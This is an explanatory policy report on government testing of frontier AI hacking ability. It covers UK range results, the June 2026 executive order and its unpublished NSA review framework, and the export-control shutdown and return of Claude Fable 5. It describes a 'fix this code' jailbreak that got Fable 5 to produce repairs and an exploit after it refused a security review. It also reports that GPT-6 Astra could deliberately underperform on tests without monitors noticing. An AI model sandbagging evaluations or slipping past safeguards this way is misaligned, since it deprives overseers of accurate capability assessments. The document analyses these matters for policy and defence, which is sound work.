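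The table compares AISI's range results. The last column gives the true success rates consistent with each result at 95 per cent confidence, calculated from the number of attempts.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks | Consistent true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
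| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The December result is strong evidence that a model can break into a well-protected network, since the models found routes that nobody had prepared for them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the network still had no security team watching it, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. The NCSC nevertheless concluded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

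Tests on real products also show a sharp rise in hacking ability, though these tests are less uniform. OpenAI's own experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but gave no hints, and the model could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts later realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its risk framework. It had rated GPT-5.5 only "High".

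Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the most difficult category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent on network attack simulations but 52 per cent on tasks about evading detection. The lower evasion score is a reason not to treat results from AISI's unwatched ranges as forecasts of what would happen against an alert security team.

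OpenAI's expert tests and Irregular's results are consistent. OpenAI showed that the model could break one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, given days to work. It published no failure rate, so its tests do not show how often the model would succeed against other targets. Irregular tested the model on many more targets and found that it still failed against the hardest.

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5 in June. A later Anthropic system card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the company's strongest models yet at hacking. They matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests.

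The same tests let governments estimate how soon such skill will be available without safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On December 8, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and had released it six months earlier. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

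### Why a failure may be the tester's fault

Completing an attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the skill or because the evaluators didn't bring the skill out. Most errors in a capability test therefore make a model look weaker than it is.

A limit on tokens can make a test understate a model's hacking ability. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve the sixth of AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but it succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could afford to run a model past these limits.

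Weak instructions and tools have a similar effect. A model may waste its budget if the prompt describes the goal poorly or the scaffold loses the record of what the model has already tried. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its simple scaffold and its cap of 2.5 million tokens understate ability when it calculates time horizons. It accepts this because a fixed set-up lets it compare models from different years. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The institute's estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the most they can do. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

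The form of access determines which of these errors a tester can detect. A government that can use only the public product is in the weakest position. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide the full extent of the model's abilities, and that caps on requests may leave too few attempts for meaningful statistics. Access to a version that does not refuse requests removes the first problem, but the result still depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it.

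Testers who can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, have a better chance of telling a refusal or a low-effort attempt from real inability. Reading the chain of thought has become less dependable, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing. Testers who can also retrain the model on hacking examples can check whether a little training reveals skill that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues argue that this gives a more reliable upper limit on ability, and that full access to the model's internal activity gives the most accurate assessment because it allows still more methods.

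One proposal sets out three levels of access for testers. Querying the model, with minimal information about it, might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Partial access to the model's internals, with substantial information about it, would suit a significant jump in ability. Full access would suit a step change in ability, or a case in which the decision to release depends on the test result. Mythos Preview would have qualified for full access on either ground.

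Evaluators with three weeks of access or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Longer access also helps them correct the error when a faulty test makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

Charnock and colleagues base their case for deeper access on a review of other people's research and did not test one model at all three levels, so it is uncertain how much deeper access would improve a hacking test. AISI obtained its main findings about Mythos Preview by giving the model tasks, tools and a large budget, which does not require seeing its internal activity. Deeper access is most valuable when a government wants to rely on a negative result, such as a finding that a model falls below a threshold and needs no special handling.

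## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order made a hacking test the starting point for American policy on unreleased models and left most of the practical rules to a framework that officials finished two months later. The White House chose not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters after official briefings.

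### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department. The Federal Register text does not mention CAISI, although the centre was already testing models under its own agreements. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that officials had pushed for the traditional security agencies to handle AI's national security risks.

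The agencies had to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. On a strict reading, that phrase refers to the choice of threshold. Defense One and the law firm Ropes & Gray take it to include decisions about individual models, which is sensible because the order assigns those decisions to no other official.

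The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask officials whether a model still under development will be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the partners' access, which may be earlier than the public release, although press accounts often treat the two as the same. If partners then use the model for another month, the public launch comes two months after the government's access began.

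Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or clearance, but that limit does not cover the rest of the order. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department could impose export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order without contradicting it. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would need another legal ground to challenge the decision.

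Companies can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot stop the government from labeling it a "covered frontier model." The label "isn't voluntary at all," wrote Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Koopman objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The NSA cannot, however, test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. It could test the model after launch. A label would then come too late for the 30-day review, but it could still give officials a reason to use another power.

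### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, that draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. AI companies argued that compulsory testing would slow them down while Chinese competitors faced no equivalent rule. They also feared it would set a precedent for government control over which technologies reach the market.

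The review in that draft may not have been compulsory. Shortly before the planned ceremony, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited people familiar with the order who described a voluntary arrangement. They expected the NSA to handle classified testing of models that companies chose to offer. The two accounts may describe different drafts, or one may be wrong. The evidence that Trump shortened the review is therefore stronger than the evidence that he removed a legal duty to take part.

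### What is known about the framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline two days earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4, officials briefed the industry. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

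The table compares the order with the account that people briefed on the framework gave in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| | Executive order | Framework, as attendees described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework, with no restrictions after release |
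| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review of a version as close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting others | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| Protection | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

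The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A model that leads the field in August may be unremarkable by December, so its status could depend on when officials assess it. A company near the boundary can ask for a ruling, but it would have to reveal that it is developing the model. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios.

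Officials asked for versions close to release rather than early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Results from a nearly finished model are more relevant because customers will use something very similar. But testing this late leaves little time to act on the results, especially if the problem is a dangerous skill in the model itself rather than a weak safeguard. A late review is therefore more useful for deciding who should get the model, and with what safeguards, than for changing what the model can do.

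The limit on employees' access could be the framework's most demanding term, but it is not clear whose employees it covers. Nolan thinks it suggests that a company's own staff would have restricted access to their model during the review. Companies often use unreleased models in their own work, which earlier proposals for governing AI have tended to overlook. If Nolan is right, a company could lose much of the use of its best model for a month. But the limit may apply mainly to officials who handle the model, since the order lists protection against insider risk among the conditions for the government's access.

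### Why open-weight models are outside the framework

The exclusion of open-weight models may be temporary. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding these models to the framework. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, sent staff to the briefing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before, though the timing does not show that he influenced the framework.

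Developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a month's wait and the work of preparing a model for review, which could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could choose to submit a model.

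Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Review before release is more valuable for them than for closed models, because developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published. The practical argument for the exclusion is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to an American intelligence agency, so including open-weight models would mostly add work for American developers.

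### How much of a release cycle 30 days takes up

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, according to Forlini, and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A full 30-day review would have taken up 54 per cent of that interval.

Other intervals were longer. About eleven weeks passed between GPT-5.5 in late April and GPT-5.6, so 30 days would have been roughly 40 per cent of that interval. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by December 1, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra, so 30 days would have been at least a third of the interval between them.

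The same dates show why companies would have objected to a 90-day review. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.6 on July 9, the review would have kept it from customers until October 7, more than a month after its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was ready. The government would have been reviewing both models at once.

If every launch moves back by 30 days, the intervals between launches can stay the same, because a company can develop its next model while officials review the current one. But each model is a month older when customers get it, and a competitor that skips the review can launch immediately. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days.

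The actual delay could also be much shorter than 30 days, since the order sets a maximum and the government could test a model while the company finishes its own checks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A government review during those weeks might have added little further delay. But the preference for nearly finished models limits this overlap, because officials would be testing a version whose safeguards were still changing.

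### What providers have said since August

GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for review because OpenAI had given it the company's highest rating for hacking ability. A full 30-day review would have had to begin on August 4, the day of the White House briefing. OpenAI's two posts about the model's safety describe the company's own tests, its safeguards and its reasons for delaying the release, but neither mentions a submission to the NSA or a review under the framework. The model went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with wider availability to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

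Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. It first gave the model to a very limited group of testers working on cybersecurity defence and planned to offer it to subscribers later, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). This sequence would fit the order, with any government review finishing before the testers got access, but it does not show that a review took place. Google had been more open in July, before the framework existed, when it said it had made an earlier model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release.

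When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 after the dispute over export controls, it said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was strengthening its work with the US government on testing before release, information sharing and research. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, describes safeguards for hacking and biology but does not mention a government review. The detailed public results from government testing of GPT-6.2 Astra came from Britain's AISI, which does not take part in the NSA's classified benchmarking.

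The companies' silence is weak evidence that they stayed out of the framework. The order requires nondisclosure rules, which may limit what participants can say, and companies would not normally describe secret tests on a product page. But the silence means customers cannot tell whether a model has been through the framework or whether the framework led a company to change anything.

### How far the NSA's role extends

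Tim Kosiba, the NSA deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "all the models" and described extensive conversations with their developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating. His goal goes beyond the framework, which covers only the most capable closed models. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence agencies to obtain advanced models for their own work.

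Reporting in December suggested that the NSA had become much more involved. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also says the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

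The report grew out of a dispute over encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing faster than expected in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA rejected this account and said it was not slowing AI.

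VandeHei does not name the rejected models or explain how officials stopped them. Some may be cases that were already public, such as the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June. It is also unclear whether any of the reviews took place under the August framework. If officials did block further models in private, section 3(c) would offer companies little protection, because it rules out a formal licence but not informal pressure.

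### The argument over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers expected the framework to be published. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

Critics with different views on regulation objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria or the reasoning behind the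 results.

Secrecy could also make it hard for companies that did not attend the briefing to decide whether to join a scheme they have not seen, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. When Axios published *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear whether any foreign government, even an American ally, could qualify as a trusted partner.

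According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. But publishing who may apply, how long a review lasts or whose employees lose access would create neither danger. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works".

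The second reason is even weaker, because agencies can publish a document and revise it later. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, has requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Even if the framework were published, the NSA would still set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes. For example, if the NSA gave a model too few attempts at a test, the model could score below the threshold without anyone outside noticing.

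The agency also has an interest in the outcome, because early access to a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities could let its own hackers use the model before most others can. No public evidence shows that this interest has influenced a decision about a model, but the secrecy would make such influence hard to detect. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead instead, so that others can see and question its work.

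Supporters of the NSA's role point to its expertise. The agency has much more experience than CAISI of real attacks on defended networks, which ordinary benchmarks measure poorly. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests, but this overstates the difference, since CAISI has found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

Liu's proposal would keep that expertise and add independent assessors as a check. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models and the standards for evaluating them, while government agencies kept the final decision. The government finances these centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, but outside institutions run them. The FedRAMP programme for cloud services already separates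 assessment from authorisation in this way.

The centres do not depend on money from AI companies, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also have secure facilities and technical staff, so Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable. But the cost may be harder to meet than Liu suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking will have. Using an assessor would also take some of the 30 days.

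The proposal protects better against company influence than against government influence. The centres already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark, and a centre that depends on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to contradict the NSA. Still, if an assessor had to record its own result before the NSA decided, cleared officials and members of Congress could see any unexplained disagreement. The order as written doesn't require anyone outside the responsible agencies to check the result.

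### Gaps in a voluntary scheme

A company can avoid the review by declining it. The Congressional Research Service also says that the criteria may be too narrow and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Both problems would remain even if every major developer joined.

The order's threshold measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The framework's mention of "national security risks" may widen the scope, but companies cannot know without a definition. CAISI's agreements already allow for tests of biological and chemical dangers, so the gap matters most for companies without one.

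Supporters see value in a scheme even if some companies don't take part. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) says the order gives the government an "early look" at certain powerful models, which makes it more aware of security risks. If the first model with a new hacking skill goes through the review, defenders can begin to prepare before competitors' models gain the same skill.

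Companies may also find it hard to refuse to take part. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with broad support tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", so companies that stay out may face informal pressure or reputational damage. Such pressure would close some of the gaps, but it would also confirm Thierer's complaint that the scheme works like a licence. A smaller company that officials never briefed is probably under less pressure, but it also has less information for deciding whether to join.

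Congress could replace this pressure with a legal duty. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill cited by the Congressional Research Service, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A statute could also set out what the government may ask for and how a company can appeal. The order gives developers little protection on either point.

### Keeping many companies' secrets in one place

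If more companies took part, the government would have more to protect. The Congressional Research Service has warned that attackers might target the collected details. This warning applies especially to a programme that examines several companies' best models before release, because a single break-in could reveal weaknesses in all of them. Copies of the models would be an even more valuable target.

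The storage rules and access logs that attendees described address this danger. Logs discourage misuse by insiders and help investigators find out who opened a model, but they do not stop an intruder who has already copied it. Involving officials from several parts of the administration also means more people need access. It would be safer to keep the model on the provider's servers and let officials test it through a secure connection, but the provider could then observe some of the government's secret tests.

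Some officials worry more about security at the companies. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Government reviewers might find weaknesses in a company's defences, but a second copy of a model gives attackers another target, even if both copies are well protected.

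Companies also worry about what the government itself might do with the information. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the intellectual property terms before agreeing to a review. The firm also expects difficulty for foreign developers, because giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise security concerns in their own countries.

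## The shutdown and return of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department restricted it on June 12, 2026. The review framework under Executive Order 14409 was seven weeks away, so officials used export controls. Anthropic and the administration spent the next 18 days negotiating over one flaw in the model's safeguards.

### From release to return

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders, and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. If a Fable user asked about certain hacking or biology topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Amazon's cloud division began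 selling Fable 5 the same day (AWS, 2026).

Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and nobody objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff also spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

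On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed those safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

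Anthropic kept the models running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone. By about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The letter restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but Fable 5 stayed offline. A third letter, on June 30,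 ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Why the order was legally new

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. When a particular transaction worries BIS, it can privately notify one company by letter that the transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

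Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

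The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere, so even an accountant in Toronto needed a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the danger from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

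It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, but never received the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

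Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed export rule still exempts finished programs. The comparison is persuasive, although it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reconstructing code.

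Alternatively, law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items, so it did not take this route.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers under the statute. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

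The form of the order also explains how officials could act in less than a day. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place (S&P Global, 2026).

Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI had examined Amazon's report before June 12. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. That result is hard to reconcile with an earlier finding that the old safeguards were dangerously weak, unless officials thought that even strong safeguards were not enough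 for a model this capable.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

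Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This fits Moussouris's description, because testing a repair often requires triggering the original flaw to show that it is gone. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the same steps could help an attacker, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

The administration's case was mainly about how Anthropic reacted. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials said they used export controls only as a last resort, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,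 2026) collects these accounts. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied that there was very little to fix. It tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the single demonstration of an attack. The company said that on June 12 the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier provider could release anything.

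Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models available until the letter came, but they disagree on whether it had a fair chance to do anything else. Anthropic later built a classifier against the technique, but it could not realistically have trained and tested one in 90 minutes. It could have withdrawn the model for a few days but chose not to.

Anthropic has better evidence than the administration on how serious the flaw was. It named the models it had compared, and an outside expert who had read the report reached a similar conclusion. The administration has not published a technical case. About 100 security professionals, including employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter arguing that Fable was not uniquely good at such work. The letter is weaker evidence because, according to Moussouris, the signers had not read the report.

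Still, Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in the report, which were either already known or planted, so it is not surprising that weaker models found them. Officials may have worried more about someone using the same request to find undiscovered flaws in important software, a task at which Mythos 5 outperforms other models. Anthropic says the technique revealed none of the model's special abilities, but neither the company nor Moussouris describes testing it on that task.

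Other claims are hard to assess. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Amazon's motives are also unclear. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, and some reports suggest Amazon told Anthropic before it told the White House.

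Politics may have made the dispute worse. According to Kahn, a source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to ask her for an outside technical opinion might have helped prompt the order.

### How the new classifier works and what it costs

Many requests about hacking are "dual use", meaning both attackers and defenders make them. Anthropic therefore sorts them into four groups. Prohibited requests, such as those for help with ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk requests include writing exploits and breaking into a network to test it, which security professionals do with permission. Fable's classifiers are meant to block both groups. Low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, often but not always get through. Benign ones, such as debugging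 and installing updates, should always get through.

A classifier cannot sort requests perfectly, so the provider has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block a range of harmless requests as well, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the classifier then yields something harmless, and an attacker needs a much stronger one to get anything dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. The company says Amazon's technique only unlocked requests within this margin.

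Independent research supports the general claim that the safeguards are strong. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried automated jailbreaks on Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models resisted most of them.

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When this happens, Fable's users see a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could also find the vulnerabilities in the report, so the classifier may do little to stop an attacker from finding them. The classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable can find.

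The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others:

- harmful requests blocked: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
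- harmful share of all blocked requests: 99 ÷ 10,098 ≈ 1 per cent

The classifier would refuse about 101 people with a legitimate purpose for every harmful request it stopped. Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change this ratio. Reducing the rate of wrongful blocks from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of blocked requests that are harmful to 9 per cent. That share also depends heavily on who is asking. If 1 request in 100 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, half of the blocked requests would be harmful. A strict classifier therefore wrongly refuses fewer people for each harmful request it stops when a provider applies it only to suspicious accounts.

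These figures are hypothetical. Anthropic announced the rate at which the new classifier catches the technique, but said only that the classifier flags harmless requests "more often". Customers therefore cannot calculate how many more refusals come with the extra protection.

Even a 1 per cent miss rate would give an attacker about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic says the answers that do get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can look for patterns of misuse after the fact. The company admits that this policy hurts its relations with customers.

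Moussouris had warned in June that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this has happened, because defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they are limited to what Fable's safeguards allow. She also expects other American providers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment. She does not measure how much the new classifier slows anyone down, but Anthropic's admission about harmless requests supports the direction of her argument.

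### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

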